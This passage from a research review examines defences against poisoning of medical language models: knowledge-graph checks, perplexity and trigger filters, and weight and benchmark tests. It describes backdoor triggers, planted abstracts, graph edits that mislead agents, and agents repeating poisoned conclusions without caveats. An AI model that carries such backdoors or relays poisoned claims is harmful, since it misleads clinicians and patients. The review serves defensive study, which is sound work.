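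A graph can also have very few useful facts. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links equivalent terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies, but Alber and colleagues found that it had too few other relations for their purpose. They could not use it to connect appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it, and estimated that UMLS covered only about 11% of the true relations in their test.

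| Graph and embedding model | Recall | Precision | Harmless passages flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS with MedCPT | 91.9% | 80.3% | 56% |
| BIOS with BioClinicalBERT | 92.8% | 74.3% | 80% |
| BIOS with general-purpose BERT | 92.8% | 73.6% | 83% |
| UMLS with MedCPT | 94.5% | 72.1% | 92% |

The check had the highest recall, meaning it caught the largest share of harmful text, when it used UMLS, because it rejected nearly everything. A vendor who advertised only recall could therefore make the worst version look like the best.

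Changes to the look-up itself had smaller effects. Handling negations raised precision for single triplets from 79.7% to 82.4%. Preferring exact matches then raised recall from 74.0% to 81.2% but lowered precision to 79.6%. The team also wrote rules for relations that cannot both be true, such as "may treat" and "contraindication", but these hardly changed the scores. The team left the rules out of the final version because writing them by hand would be impractical for a graph with many kinds of relation.

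### From model output to training data

Alber and colleagues present the check as a way to screen a model's answers. The program could process training data in the same way, but cleaning a training set is a different task. They tested the check on short, mostly harmful completions from small models, whereas a fine-tuning file may contain long patient notes, nearly all of them unpoisoned.

In their data-security survey, Chen and colleagues recommend validating training data against a knowledge graph and describe this method as particularly effective in biomedicine. They also say developers need to specify the graph, the rules for matching concepts and relations, and the rule for rejecting a claim, so that others can repeat the check. These requirements are sensible, but the test by Alber and colleagues does not establish that the method works on training data.

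Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the open web up to December 2026 found no experiment that filtered a medical fine-tuning set against a knowledge graph and then measured whether the trained model was safer. Researchers have instead used graphs to create training data. *MedReason* (2025) describes medical reasoning examples built with the help of a graph. Training on them improved several models' scores on medical questions. A hospital that trained only on such examples would avoid poisoned notes, but it would depend on the graph being sound, and its model would learn nothing from the hospital's own notes.

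Data generated from a graph can still need a further check, because a correct link between two concepts evidently does not guarantee a usable question and answer. *BioGraphletQA* (2026) generated questions and answers from small pieces of a biomedical graph, then used a language model to check whether each question made sense and each answer was right. The model relied on its general knowledge, not on the graph. Only 45% of the pairs, or 119,856, passed.

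Ordinary medical data may contain so many weak answers that poison is hard to distinguish. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, without a graph, to score the safety of a public set of 100,000 medical questions and answers, and only 27.68% were rated relatively safe. The rest were the kind of text that developers already use, not samples planted by the researchers, and a filter has to find an attacker's samples among them.

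### What the false alarms would cost

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 fine-tuning samples, 50 of them poisoned. If the published scores held, the check would catch about 46 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 5,600 of the other 9,950. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flagged sample would need almost 190 hours, and fewer than one in 100 of those samples would be poisoned.

The share of flagged samples that are truly poisoned depends on how common poison is:

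Precision = *πR* / [*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*]

Here *π* is the poisoning rate, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate. The poisoning rate was about 71% in the test by Alber and colleagues, but it is 0.5% in the hospital's file. Recall is fixed at 91.9% throughout the table, while the false-positive rate varies.

| False-positive rate | Sound samples flagged | Poisoned share of flagged samples |
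|---|---|---|
| 56% | about 5,600 | 0.8% |
| 22% | about 2,200 | 2% |
| 5% | about 500 | 8% |
| 0.5% | about 50 | 48% |

The hospital could delete every flagged sample instead of reading it. This would leave about 4,300 samples, four of them poisoned. Attacks often need a minimum number of poisoned examples, so reducing them from 50 to four could stop an attack. A hospital with plenty of data might accept the loss.

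The check flags accurate statements mainly because the graph lacks them, so deleting the flagged samples would remove much of what the hospital's notes say about new treatments and rare diseases. Those are also the subjects on which a model has the smallest amount of accurate text to offset false claims.

Longer records would make the problem worse. The scores for single triplets imply that the check rejects about 48% of the sound ones. If one rejected triplet is enough to flag a record and the check's errors are independent, a note with five sound triplets has a 96% chance of being flagged. In practice these errors tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but a discharge note can contain far more than five medical statements.

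### Attacks that leave no false triplet

A check against a knowledge graph can catch a poisoned sample only if the sample contains a false medical statement. The table applies this condition to the attacks in earlier sections. Its entries are judgements based on how the check works, since nobody has run the attacks' datasets through it.

| Attack | What the poisoned sample contains | Would the check flag the poison? |
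|---|---|---|
| False articles about a drug | A use or effect that the drug does not have | Often |
| Wrong drug for a side effect | A false treatment claim | Often |
| Ibuprofen and warfarin for most patients | Two drugs in a list, perhaps with no claim about the pair | Only if the extraction step links them |
| Refusing a vaccine | A reason why one patient should not have it | Sometimes |
| Needless scans | True statements about what a scan can show | No |
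| False explanations about fever | Fine distinctions between types of fever | Probably not |
| Mortality backdoor | A real note with two stray letters and a wrong outcome | No |
| Advertising a clinic | The name of a clinic | No |
| Weight editing | No sample at all | No |

This check is well suited to the breast cancer attack by Das and colleagues. One of the attack's false claims was that mesna reduces diarrhoea, so the program would look for "mesna, may treat, diarrhoea" in the graph and probably not find it.

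The graph check fails most clearly on the recommendations for needless scans that Yang and colleagues planted. An MRI scan can help diagnose many conditions, so the graph may well support a sentence that recommends one. But the graph contains only general facts, so it can't show that a particular patient doesn't need the scan.

The matching step could hide the errors in the false fever explanations. One of them links typhoid with remittent fever instead of continued fever. If the graph has only a general concept of fever, both versions produce the same triplet, "typhoid, may cause, fever", and the program accepts both.

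If a poisoned sample pairs a secret trigger with a false claim about a drug, the program can flag the claim without recognising the trigger, whereas someone testing the finished model for backdoors would have to find the trigger first. The check does not help against a backdoor that only changes a label, as in the mortality attack, where the note remains true apart from the stray letters.

If a model's weights have been edited, a hospital would have to use the check as it was first used, to screen the model's answers. The program would probably flag the false insulin claim that Han and colleagues planted if someone asked a question that led the model to repeat it.

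### Following paths instead of single links

The check by Alber and colleagues accepts a claim only if the graph contains the exact link the claim states. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, describe a more flexible method, FAITH, which also considers indirect routes between two concepts. They tested it on models' answers to medical questions, and the tests involved no deliberate poisoning.

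GPT-4o first breaks an answer into triplets. The program then matches each concept to UMLS and finds the shortest path between the two. For a claim *t* and a path *p* with *k* concepts, the score is:

*W*(*p*, *t*) = *S*(*p*, *t*) / [Σ *e*^(100 × *PR*ᵢ) / *u*ᵢ₋₁ + 1/*u*ₖ₋₁]

*S* measures how closely the relations along the path resemble the relation in the claim. The sum runs over the intermediate concepts. *PR* is the PageRank of each concept, which measures how central it is in the graph, and *u* measures how closely each relation on the path is associated with the claim's relation.

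Suppose *S* is 0.8 and every *u* is 1. A direct link scores 0.8. A path through one obscure concept, with a PageRank close to zero, scores about 0.8/2, or 0.4. A path through one very general concept, with a PageRank of 0.01, scores 0.8/(2.72 + 1), or about 0.22. The score is lower because general concepts connect almost everything, so a path through one is weak evidence.

Zhou and colleagues asked 20 UK clinicians to rate answers to 16 exam questions. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the clinicians' ratings, the highest of the automated measures they tried. The sample was small, at most 50 answers, because each clinician rated five answers and at least two clinicians rated each one.

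The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in answers they considered faulty. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%. In 83.6% of the faulty answers, the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest. FAITH may therefore be more useful for deciding what an expert should read first than for deleting samples automatically. A hospital could review the lowest-scoring 5% of its file, or 500 samples in 10,000, although no test shows how many poisoned samples that would include.

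FAITH did well with UMLS, although the same graph had failed for Alber and colleagues. FAITH can use indirect paths between concepts that have no direct link, which partly makes up for missing relations. It also leaves out any claim whose concepts it cannot match, treating the claim as unverifiable rather than false.

*KGARevion* (2024) describes an AI agent for biomedical questions that makes a similar distinction. The agent discards a triplet if the graph contains both concepts and a fine-tuned language model classifies the triplet as false. If either concept is missing from the graph, the agent keeps the triplet, on the assumption that the graph is incomplete.

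This rule would avoid rejecting many legitimate samples about new drugs, but attackers could easily exploit it. False claims about an invented disease such as bixonimania, or about a drug too new for the graph, would count as unverifiable. A hospital that used the rule would need another way to check unverifiable samples, such as sending them to a pharmacist.

Zhou and colleagues found that the cheaper open models Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were only slightly worse than GPT-4o at extracting claims. A hospital could therefore run one of them on its own computers to extract claims from fine-tuning data, without sending patient notes to an outside company.

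FAITH also depends on the quality of its graph. Its performance fell when the researchers randomly deleted 20% of the concepts or randomly added 20% more links. An attacker would choose which links to add and might need only one.

### One planted abstract

Software can build a medical graph by reading papers, as it did for BIOS, so anyone who gets a false paper into the collection may also get a false triplet into the graph. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* with Scorpius, a system that writes a false abstract to promote a chosen drug for a chosen disease. They added the abstracts to a private copy of the literature and did not publish them.

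Their graph came from 3,818,528 abstracts and covered 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. A separate program used the graph to rank drugs by their relevance to a disease, as a company looking for new treatments might. With a single planted abstract, 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs rose from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

An earlier experiment in the same study is more relevant to checking training data than that ranking task, because it measured whether a false abstract creates a direct link. The team picked 2,000 unlinked drug–disease pairs and, for each pair, substituted its names for the drug and disease in a real abstract. The team then ran four extraction programs on the altered text, and each linked at least 30% of the pairs. Even after the team replaced 60% of the words at random, at least 20% of the pairs still became linked.

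If a planted abstract adds just one link to the graph, such as "drug X, may treat, disease Y", a check that looks up single triplets will accept every poisoned sample that repeats the claim. The attacker would have to publish the abstract before someone built or updated the graph. The result applies to the extraction programs in the study, not to BIOS itself.

The way the software combined papers helps explain the weakness. If papers described different relations between the same drug and disease, the software chose the most common one. Other papers could therefore override a false abstract about a well-studied pair, but if no other paper linked the pair, the software used the false relation. Consistent with this, rare and new drugs were easier to promote.

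GPT-4 failed to detect 78.2% of the false papers, even at its stricter setting. A filter that removed suspicious links from the graph worked better at its highest setting, but it also removed many real links. If the graph were used to check training data, each missing real link could cause more false alarms.

Graphs that language models build from documents have the same weakness. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes small wording changes in source texts that altered nearly the whole graph in one general-purpose system. The original and altered graphs shared only about 8% of their combined links. *KEPo* (2026) describes planted text that presents a false claim as the latest development in knowledge of a subject. One of its test collections was medical. Such text could be persuasive in medicine, where new guidelines replace old ones. Both attacks target systems that retrieve facts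 to answer questions, but a training-data check that used the same kind of graph would inherit the false links.

### Changing the graph directly

An insider may be able to alter a graph without publishing anything. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) altered a graph that AI agents consult while they work. The graph described computer code, not medicine, and had about 42 million nodes, or entries. They assumed the attacker could write to the database, which is realistic where every tool connects through one shared account.

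In one scenario, the team added three entries to the graph, including one for a security function that did not exist. Before the change, an agent correctly reported that it could not confirm any protection against a common attack. Afterwards, it found the invented function and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control. Each of the team's attacks needed only one or two changes to the graph per objective.

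The team tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When a question directed the model to the planted entry, the model accepted the false claim in all 269 valid trials. With open-ended questions, acceptance ranged from 3% to 55%, so the first result depends on the wording of the question as well as the models' reliance on the graph.

A look-up check is more exposed than these agents because the graph is its only source. It accepts any positive claim that the graph contains, so someone who can edit both the graph and the training file could add a false triplet and then samples that repeat it. They could also delete a true triplet and add samples that deny it, since the check accepts a negated claim when it cannot find the positive one.

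Read-only access removed the direct route in the code experiment. Instructing the models to be careful had no effect. Letting an agent compare the graph with other tools reduced its acceptance of planted facts from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model.

The same idea could help with medical checks. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes a system that combines a graph with a test of whether retrieved text supports a claim. The paper gives the example of a badly chosen passage that seems to support giving aspirin to children with viral infections. A graph can record that aspirin is unsuitable for these children because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness. An attacker would then have to corrupt the graph and the retrieved text separately, unless the same planted paper had reached both.

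### Curation and source weighting

Experts can check a graph for false entries, but reading 416,302 triplets one by one would take years. Reviewing concepts is faster. *GraphCare* (2023), which uses graphs to predict patients' outcomes, had medical professionals help remove inaccurate or misleading entries. This review deleted 27 of 4,626 groups of concepts, along with 3,393 triplets. Reviewing concepts can remove an invented disease, but it would not find a false link between a real drug and a real disease, which is what Scorpius creates.

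Software can also look for suspicious links. *Biomedical Knowledge Graph Refinement with Embedding and Logic Rules* (2020) defines a task in which a program must find false triplets planted in a COVID-19 graph. Its test set had 97 false triplets and 103 true ones. As with the passages in the test by Alber and colleagues, a good score on such a mixture would be little evidence of how well the program would work on a graph in which one triplet in 100,000 is false.

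Graph builders can also give some sources more weight. Yang, Xu and colleagues found that a graph built from preprints was generally easier to poison than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. They also found that larger graphs with more types of concept were more resistant, though still vulnerable when the filter was weak.

A simple rule would add up the weights of all the independent sources that state a triplet and accept it only if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a peer-reviewed paper counts as 1, a preprint counts as 0.2 and a triplet needs a total of 2. An attacker would then have to plant ten preprints or two peer-reviewed papers. Getting two false papers through peer review is much harder than uploading one preprint, although peer review can fail, and bixonimania was cited as real in a peer-reviewed journal.

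The strict rule would also remove true facts known from only one good study, and the check would then flag legitimate samples that mention them. A hospital could limit this problem by applying the rule only to claims that could do serious harm if wrong, such as maximum doses and drug interactions. It may not need a graph built from papers for those claims, because official drug labels and interaction databases already cover many of them.

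## Other checks on data and base models before fine-tuning

A knowledge graph can expose false medical statements, but many poisoned samples, such as those in the mortality and clinic attacks, contain no false statements. A hospital can also screen samples by how odd their wording is, how strongly single words change a model's output, or how closely they resemble samples an expert has already checked. It can also check where a downloaded dataset or base model came from.

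### Perplexity filters

A text's perplexity, its unpredictability to a language model, depends on the probabilities of its *N* tokens:

Perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens)]

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A filter needs only a language model and a cut-off. It calculates the perplexity of each sample and removes those above the cut-off.

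A short trigger can have little effect on the perplexity of a long text, because perplexity averages over all tokens. Suppose one token is a stray "cf" with a probability of one in 100,000, and every other token has a probability of one in ten. The "cf" raises the perplexity of a 20-token sentence from 10 to about 16, but raises that of a 700-token note only to 10.1. ONION, the older defence described earlier, avoids this problem by deleting one word at a time and looking for words whose removal makes the text much more predictable.

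Neither method works well when the poison is fluent. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on real medical reports that GPT-5 had rewritten to change the findings but keep the clinical style. The attack planted these reports, with matching images, in a database that a model searches while it answers, rather than in training data. In a test on chest X-rays, 75.9% of searches returned at least one poisoned item among the top five results without the filter, and 74.1% did with it.

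A perplexity filter can also remove genuine text. Many of the hospital notes Yang and colleagues used for their vaccine and drug attacks contained odd symbols and placeholder names left over from de-identification before GPT-4 shortened them. The harmful answers were fluent, machine-written prose. A filter run on a mixture of the original notes and these answers might delete the notes first.

### SCOUT: words with too much influence

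Afane and colleagues designed SCOUT, published in December 2025, to find triggers that read naturally, such as "fever" in their attack on diagnoses. Its inputs are a labelled training set and the label that the attacker is trying to produce. It works in four steps:

1. It trains a small temporary classifier, the probe, on a subset with equal numbers of examples for each label.
2. It takes every example with the target label, deletes one word at a time, and records how far the probe's score for that label falls.
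3. It averages these falls for each word across all the examples that contain it.
4. It treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers and deletes the target-label examples that contain them.

In symbols, the influence of a word *w* is the average of:

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *w*)

Here *f* is the probe's score for the target label and *x* is an example. If a note scores 6 for hypertension with the word "fever" and 2.5 without it, the word's influence in that note is 3.5. SCOUT would then delete notes that mention fever and have the hypertension label, but keep those that link fever with an infection. The hospital discards the probe and trains its real model on the remaining notes. In two of the medical tests, building the probe added 19% to 32% to the training time.

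The table shows attack success rates, with ranges that cover all the models and datasets tested.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 91–100% | 5–30% | 3–24% |
| One fixed sentence | 89–100% | 8–42% | 0–27% |
| Sentence structure | 55–99% | 22–74% | 9–56% |
| Biblical style | 96–99% | 29–77% | 42–67% |
| Invented app name (ViralApp) | 95–100% | 67–76% | 25–44% |
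| "Fever" | 69–96% | 51–73% | 25–31% |
| Words about eyesight (Referral) | 31–100% | 0–86% | 0–52% |

SCOUT was clearly better than ONION on the medically worded triggers, but it usually left a working backdoor. A diagnostic tool is not safe if a trigger still works a quarter of the time. SCOUT was not the best defence in every test, although Afane and colleagues describe it as consistently ahead. In one of the three fever classifiers, for example, two other methods reduced the attack success rate slightly more.

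SCOUT has difficulty detecting triggers based on style or sentence structure because no single word carries the trigger. Poisoning without a trigger is even harder to detect. If nearly every patient in a file receives ibuprofen with warfarin, the patients' notes contain no unusual word for SCOUT to find.

The defender also has to know the target label. The fever experiment used a dataset with 22 medical conditions, so a hospital that didn't suspect a particular condition would have to run the check 22 times. Each run would flag some words even in clean data, because SCOUT flags a fixed top percentage. With a cut-off at the top 1%, it would always flag 20 words for a label whose examples contain 2,000 different words. For hypertension, the flagged words could easily include "pressure". Tasks with open-ended answers have no fixed label, and Afane and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks remain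 largely unexplored.

### SAGE: comparison with a few verified samples

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts from samples that an expert has inspected, including some confirmed as poisoned. Its standard set had only 22 samples, made up of two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones.

SAGE first trains a network on a separate dataset to turn each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples get similar lists. It then compares every unchecked example with the verified ones and calculates a poison score:

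Score = Σ *g*ⱼ *e*^(*τs*ⱼ) / Σ *e*^(*τs*ⱼ)

Both sums run over the verified examples. *s*ⱼ is the similarity to verified example *j*, *g*ⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and *τ* controls how much weight the closest matches get. SAGE deletes any example that scores 0.5 or more. For instance, suppose *τ* is 13 and the verified set has 20 clean examples and 2 poisoned ones. An example with a similarity of 0.6 to every clean example and 0.9 to both poisoned ones scores 0.83, so SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to the poisoned ones were 0.7, it would score 0.27 and stay.

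The tests used only images, from two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The attacks left every label correct and altered the pictures too slightly for a person to notice. In the main tests, 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisoned so that the model would misclassify one chosen picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and wrongly deleted about 0.6% to 1% of the clean images. It reduced the success rate of the two stronger attacks from 75% to 100% of trials to at most 5%.

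Backdoors were harder to remove. Across four attacks, the share of triggered images that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted fell from 90–94% to 13–46%. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, but attack success still fell from 30% to 10%.

Nobody has shown that this method works on clinical text, and Han, Atefi and colleagues state that data other than images would need separate evaluation. The method also relies on poisoned samples resembling one another. That may be true of a file that repeats one drug pair, but the false fever explanations each contained a different error. An attacker could vary the poisoned samples on purpose.

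SAGE's accuracy also depends on how the clean examples are chosen. It wrongly deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when the examples were picked at random, compared with about 200 when they were balanced across the classes. A hospital would probably need verified examples from each kind of note and each specialty.

Finding the first two poisons may be the hardest part. If 1% of a file is poisoned, an expert who recognised every poisoned sample would have to read about 200 samples on average to find two. Real experts miss many, and Han, Atefi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators overlooked more than 86% of image poisons that had correct labels.

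### How well people find poisoned text

Yang, Zheng and colleagues ran a small test with medical text. They asked two doctoral candidates in medicine to find the poisoned texts in a pool of 200, and varied how many there were. They report the average F1, which can be written as:

F1 = 2 × poisoned texts found / (all texts flagged + all poisoned texts)

The table compares the candidates with two hypothetical reviewers. One always finds half of the poisoned texts and flags 10% of the clean ones, and the other flags every text.

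| Poisoned texts in the pool | Doctoral candidates | Finds half, wrongly flags 10% | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 0.087 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 5 (2.5%) | 0.231 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 10 (5%) | 0.370 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 20 (10%) | 0.486 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The candidates did better than a reviewer who flags everything, so they could recognise some of the poison. But most of the rise from 0.087 to 0.486 could happen without them getting any better at it. The imaginary reviewer's score rises almost as much with no change in skill, because precision improves when poison is more common, as with the graph check. In a fine-tuning file of 10,000 samples with 50 poisoned, the same reviewer would find 25 of the poisoned samples and wrongly flag about 1,000 clean ones.

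Two reviewers are too few for a firm estimate, and the texts came from the retrieval attack, not from a poisoned training set. That attack changed matters of judgement, such as how severe a finding was. If a report calls a massive abnormality "moderate", a reader cannot notice the error without seeing the scan. A dangerous drug combination or a false maximum dose should be easier for reviewers to spot.

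### How well AI models find it

Yang and colleagues, who poisoned models with harmful advice about patients, report that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at telling clean answers from malicious ones. They do not describe the test.

The figure of under 1% is more plausibly the share of harmful answers that GPT-4 caught than its overall accuracy. GPT-4 would then have accepted nearly everything, and its accuracy on an equal mixture of clean and harmful answers would be about 50%. An overall accuracy below 1% would make little sense. The team had one clean and one harmful answer for each patient and question, so guessing would be right about half the time. A model that was wrong more than 99% of the time would be an excellent detector, because a hospital could reverse its answers. Either way, the figure is for a model that is now long out of date.

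More recent models also miss poisoned data when nobody asks them to look for it. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (July 2026), Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah altered public datasets on five subjects, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. They gave research questions to three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which searched for data and analysed it themselves. The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84% of 450 runs but flagged the manipulation in only 6%. In almost half of the runs, they presented the false conclusion without any caveat. Sometimes they found both versions and questioned the methods behind the genuine one.

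A structured audit helped much more than a general instruction to be rigorous. In a second experiment, the team told agents to act as careful, critical scientists, and they flagged the poison in 31% of runs. Other agents received the same instruction and also carried out five checks:

- looking for papers that refer to the dataset
- examining signs of popularity, such as downloads
- searching for statistical anomalies
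- comparing the dataset with related ones
- considering the possibility of poisoning

These agents flagged the poisoned data in 77% of runs and never presented the false conclusion without a caveat, but they still used the data in 40% of runs. The most informative warning signs were simple anomalies, such as impossible values, and disagreement with related datasets.

None of the subjects was medical, and the agents analysed tables rather than choosing text for fine-tuning. But a developer who asks an agent to collect public medical datasets would face a similar risk. The audit's comparison with related data would also work well on hospital records. For example, if one contributor's notes recommend an MRI scan twice as often as everyone else's for similar patients, the difference should be investigated.

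### Hashes, signatures and logs

Download counts are weak evidence that a file is sound, because an attacker can inflate them. Gyevnár and colleagues note that most platforms they tested count the owner's own downloads. They call for provenance that others can verify, for example through certificates from a trusted third party.

The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, which changes if even one weight in the file changes. Han and colleagues, who planted false medical facts by editing a model's weights, suggest comparing the hash of a third-party model with that of the copy on its official hub. This would expose their own attack if someone edited a well-known model and passed it off as the original.

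A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. If a dishonest employee altered the model before its release, or the developer trained it on poisoned web pages, the official copy contains the tampering and the hashes still match. An attacker who controls the download page can also replace both the file and the hash shown beside it. Converting the file to another format changes its hash, so a mismatch does not prove an attack.

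A digital signature deals with that last problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who swaps the file cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. Publishers can also sign datasets, which shows who approved the data and that nobody has changed it since. But if an insider added false notes before the hospital signed its dataset, the signature will still be valid.

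Han and colleagues also recommend a permanent log with a new entry for every fine-tuning run or update. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Anyone who rewrites an old entry then has to change every later hash, which an auditor with a separate copy of the latest hash would notice. The log can limit the damage from poisoning but does not prevent it. If it records who supplied each sample, a hospital that discovers one false note can find the contributor's other notes and every model trained on them.

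They also propose requiring a model to pass automated medical tests before an update is accepted, and requiring a set number of users with clinical backgrounds to verify its quality. They concede that nobody has extensively validated measures such as hashes and permanent logs in large practical deployments.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will legally require high-risk AI systems to have some protection against poisoning. Under Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data (data poisoning) or of pre-trained components (model poisoning). A base model from a public hub would count as a pre-trained component.

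The article requires only measures that suit the circumstances and risks, without naming a method or setting a minimum detection rate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. It is unclear how the duty applies to insiders. A clerk who is allowed to edit records is not obviously an "unauthorised third party", although the sentence on data poisoning is not limited to such parties.

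The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the new deadlines became law on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including emergency patient triage software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A timeline from SAIG lists medical devices among those products, so the later date applies to many clinical tools.

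The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards on how to comply (Data Protection Report, 2026). Those standards could turn a general duty into specific checks on data and base models. Some hospital software may still fall outside the high-risk categories. For example, a model that only drafts discharge letters might not count as a medical device, and Article 15 would then not require its developer to check for poisoning.

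## Testing a finished model for tampering

A hospital that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, so it has to test the model itself. It can compare exam scores, measure the weights, reword questions or search for a trigger. Several of these tests need an untampered version of the same model for comparison, which the hospital may not have.

### Exam scores of clean and poisoned models

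Exam benchmarks are the easiest test to run, but Alber and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well on them as clean models did. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites this result as evidence that benchmark scores cannot be the main sign of safety.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* lists seven tests, five of them medical. Language models tend to favour answers in certain positions, such as the first, so the team also averaged each model's answers over every order of the options. But models with 1.3 billion weights and no instruction training usually do little better than guessing on medical exams. If these models were also close to guessing, poisoning could hardly have lowered their scores.

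GPT-4o has much more medical knowledge that poisoning could degrade. For each of their three tasks, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one version on only normal answers and another on only harmful ones, then tested both on three medical benchmarks. Each cell gives the clean model's score first, then the poisoned model's.

| Fine-tuning task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.93% → 78.87% | 73.58% → 69.88% | 64.30% → 62.30% |
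| Drug advice | 80.83% → 80.20% | 73.06% → 71.72% | 67.70% → 61.20% |
| Choice of tests | 80.20% → 81.46% | 72.36% → 72.70% | 61.60% → 64.30% |

Yang and colleagues describe the scores as being at the same level. That is fair for most of the table, and the model that learned to order needless scans even did slightly better than its clean counterpart. Two of the drops are too large to dismiss, however. A standard error measures how much a score would vary with a different sample of questions. For the difference between two independent scores, it is:

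*s* = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

The standard error is about 1 percentage point for MedMCQA and 2.1 points for PubMedQA. The vaccine model's 3.7-point drop on MedMCQA is about 3.7 standard errors, and the drug model's 6.5-point drop on PubMedQA is about 3.1. With nine comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one gap of 3.1 standard errors or more about 2% of the time.

Standard errors do not account for differences between training runs. The three clean models scored between 61.6% and 67.7% on PubMedQA, so the drug-poisoned model's 61.2% is only 0.4 points below the lowest clean score. The MedMCQA result is more convincing, because the clean models scored within about 1.2 points of one another and the vaccine-poisoned model scored 2.5 points below the lowest of them.

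Benchmarks can therefore sometimes detect poisoning, but an auditor would have noticed these drops only by comparing each model with a clean one trained for the same task. A score of 69.88% on MedMCQA does not look suspicious by itself, and it does not show that the problem concerns vaccines. A few direct questions about vaccination would reveal much more, since this model recommended the vaccine for only 20% of patients.

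Smaller amounts of poisoned data leave weaker traces. *PoisonForge* (2026) compares 12 general-purpose models with versions fine-tuned on data that was 1% poisoned. Across three general benchmarks, the scores differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point and never by more than 3.4. The poisoned model scored slightly higher in 16 of the 36 comparisons. Han and colleagues likewise report that models with edited facts kept their performance on other biomedical tasks.

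### Signs of tampering in an adapter's weights

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of poisoning in the weights. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.3 70B on data with 0%, 50% or 100% harmful answers and compared the largest absolute values in the adapters' weight matrices. These values tended to rise with the share of harmful answers. This trend was clearer in the *B* matrices than in the *A* matrices, possibly because *B* normally starts at zero, so its final values come entirely from training.

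They then tried to repair the poisoned model by shrinking the adapter's weights:

*x*new = *x*(1 − *αe*^(−*x*))

Here *x* is a weight and *α* sets the strength of the repair. Values of 0.004 for *A* and 0.008 for *B* made the distribution of weights look roughly normal again. The repair worked best on X-rays, where attack success fell from 100% to 72%. It worked less well on the tasks that were easier to attack.

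The 72% is hard to interpret because "attack success" could mean two things here. If it means the share of patients for whom the model recommended an X-ray, the repair roughly restored the original behaviour, since Llama-3.3 recommended one for 74% of the test patients before any fine-tuning. If it means the share of clean answers that the attack changed, most of the damage remained.

The formula's effect also seems too small to explain a 28-point fall. Yang and colleagues say that it scales large values more than small ones, but adapter weights are usually far below 1, where *e*^(−*x*) is close to 1, so the formula shrinks almost every weight by the same tiny proportion. Even the strongest settings they tried would reduce the product *BA* by only about 2.4%. The published formula may be incomplete, or many of the X-ray decisions may have been so close that a small change reversed them.

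Using the weight comparison to detect tampering requires a clean model for reference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that without one, nobody can tell whether a model's weights are unusually large. The reference adapter also has to be trained in a similar way, because a higher learning rate or a longer run can enlarge the weights without any poison.

Two studies of general-purpose models show how much the choice of reference matters. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted backdoors in adapters that classify messages as safe or malicious. Lelle measured the overall size of the change *BA* in each of an adapter's 196 tables, then calculated how much that size varied across them. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the variation was greater for all 30 poisoned adapters than for any of the four clean ones.

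The same measure worked poorly in a model with 7 billion weights, where its AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Random differences between training runs affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. A cut-off chosen for rank-16 adapters also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagging every clean one of rank 32.

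Four clean adapters are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A test that wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters would still flag none of the four about 6% of the time.

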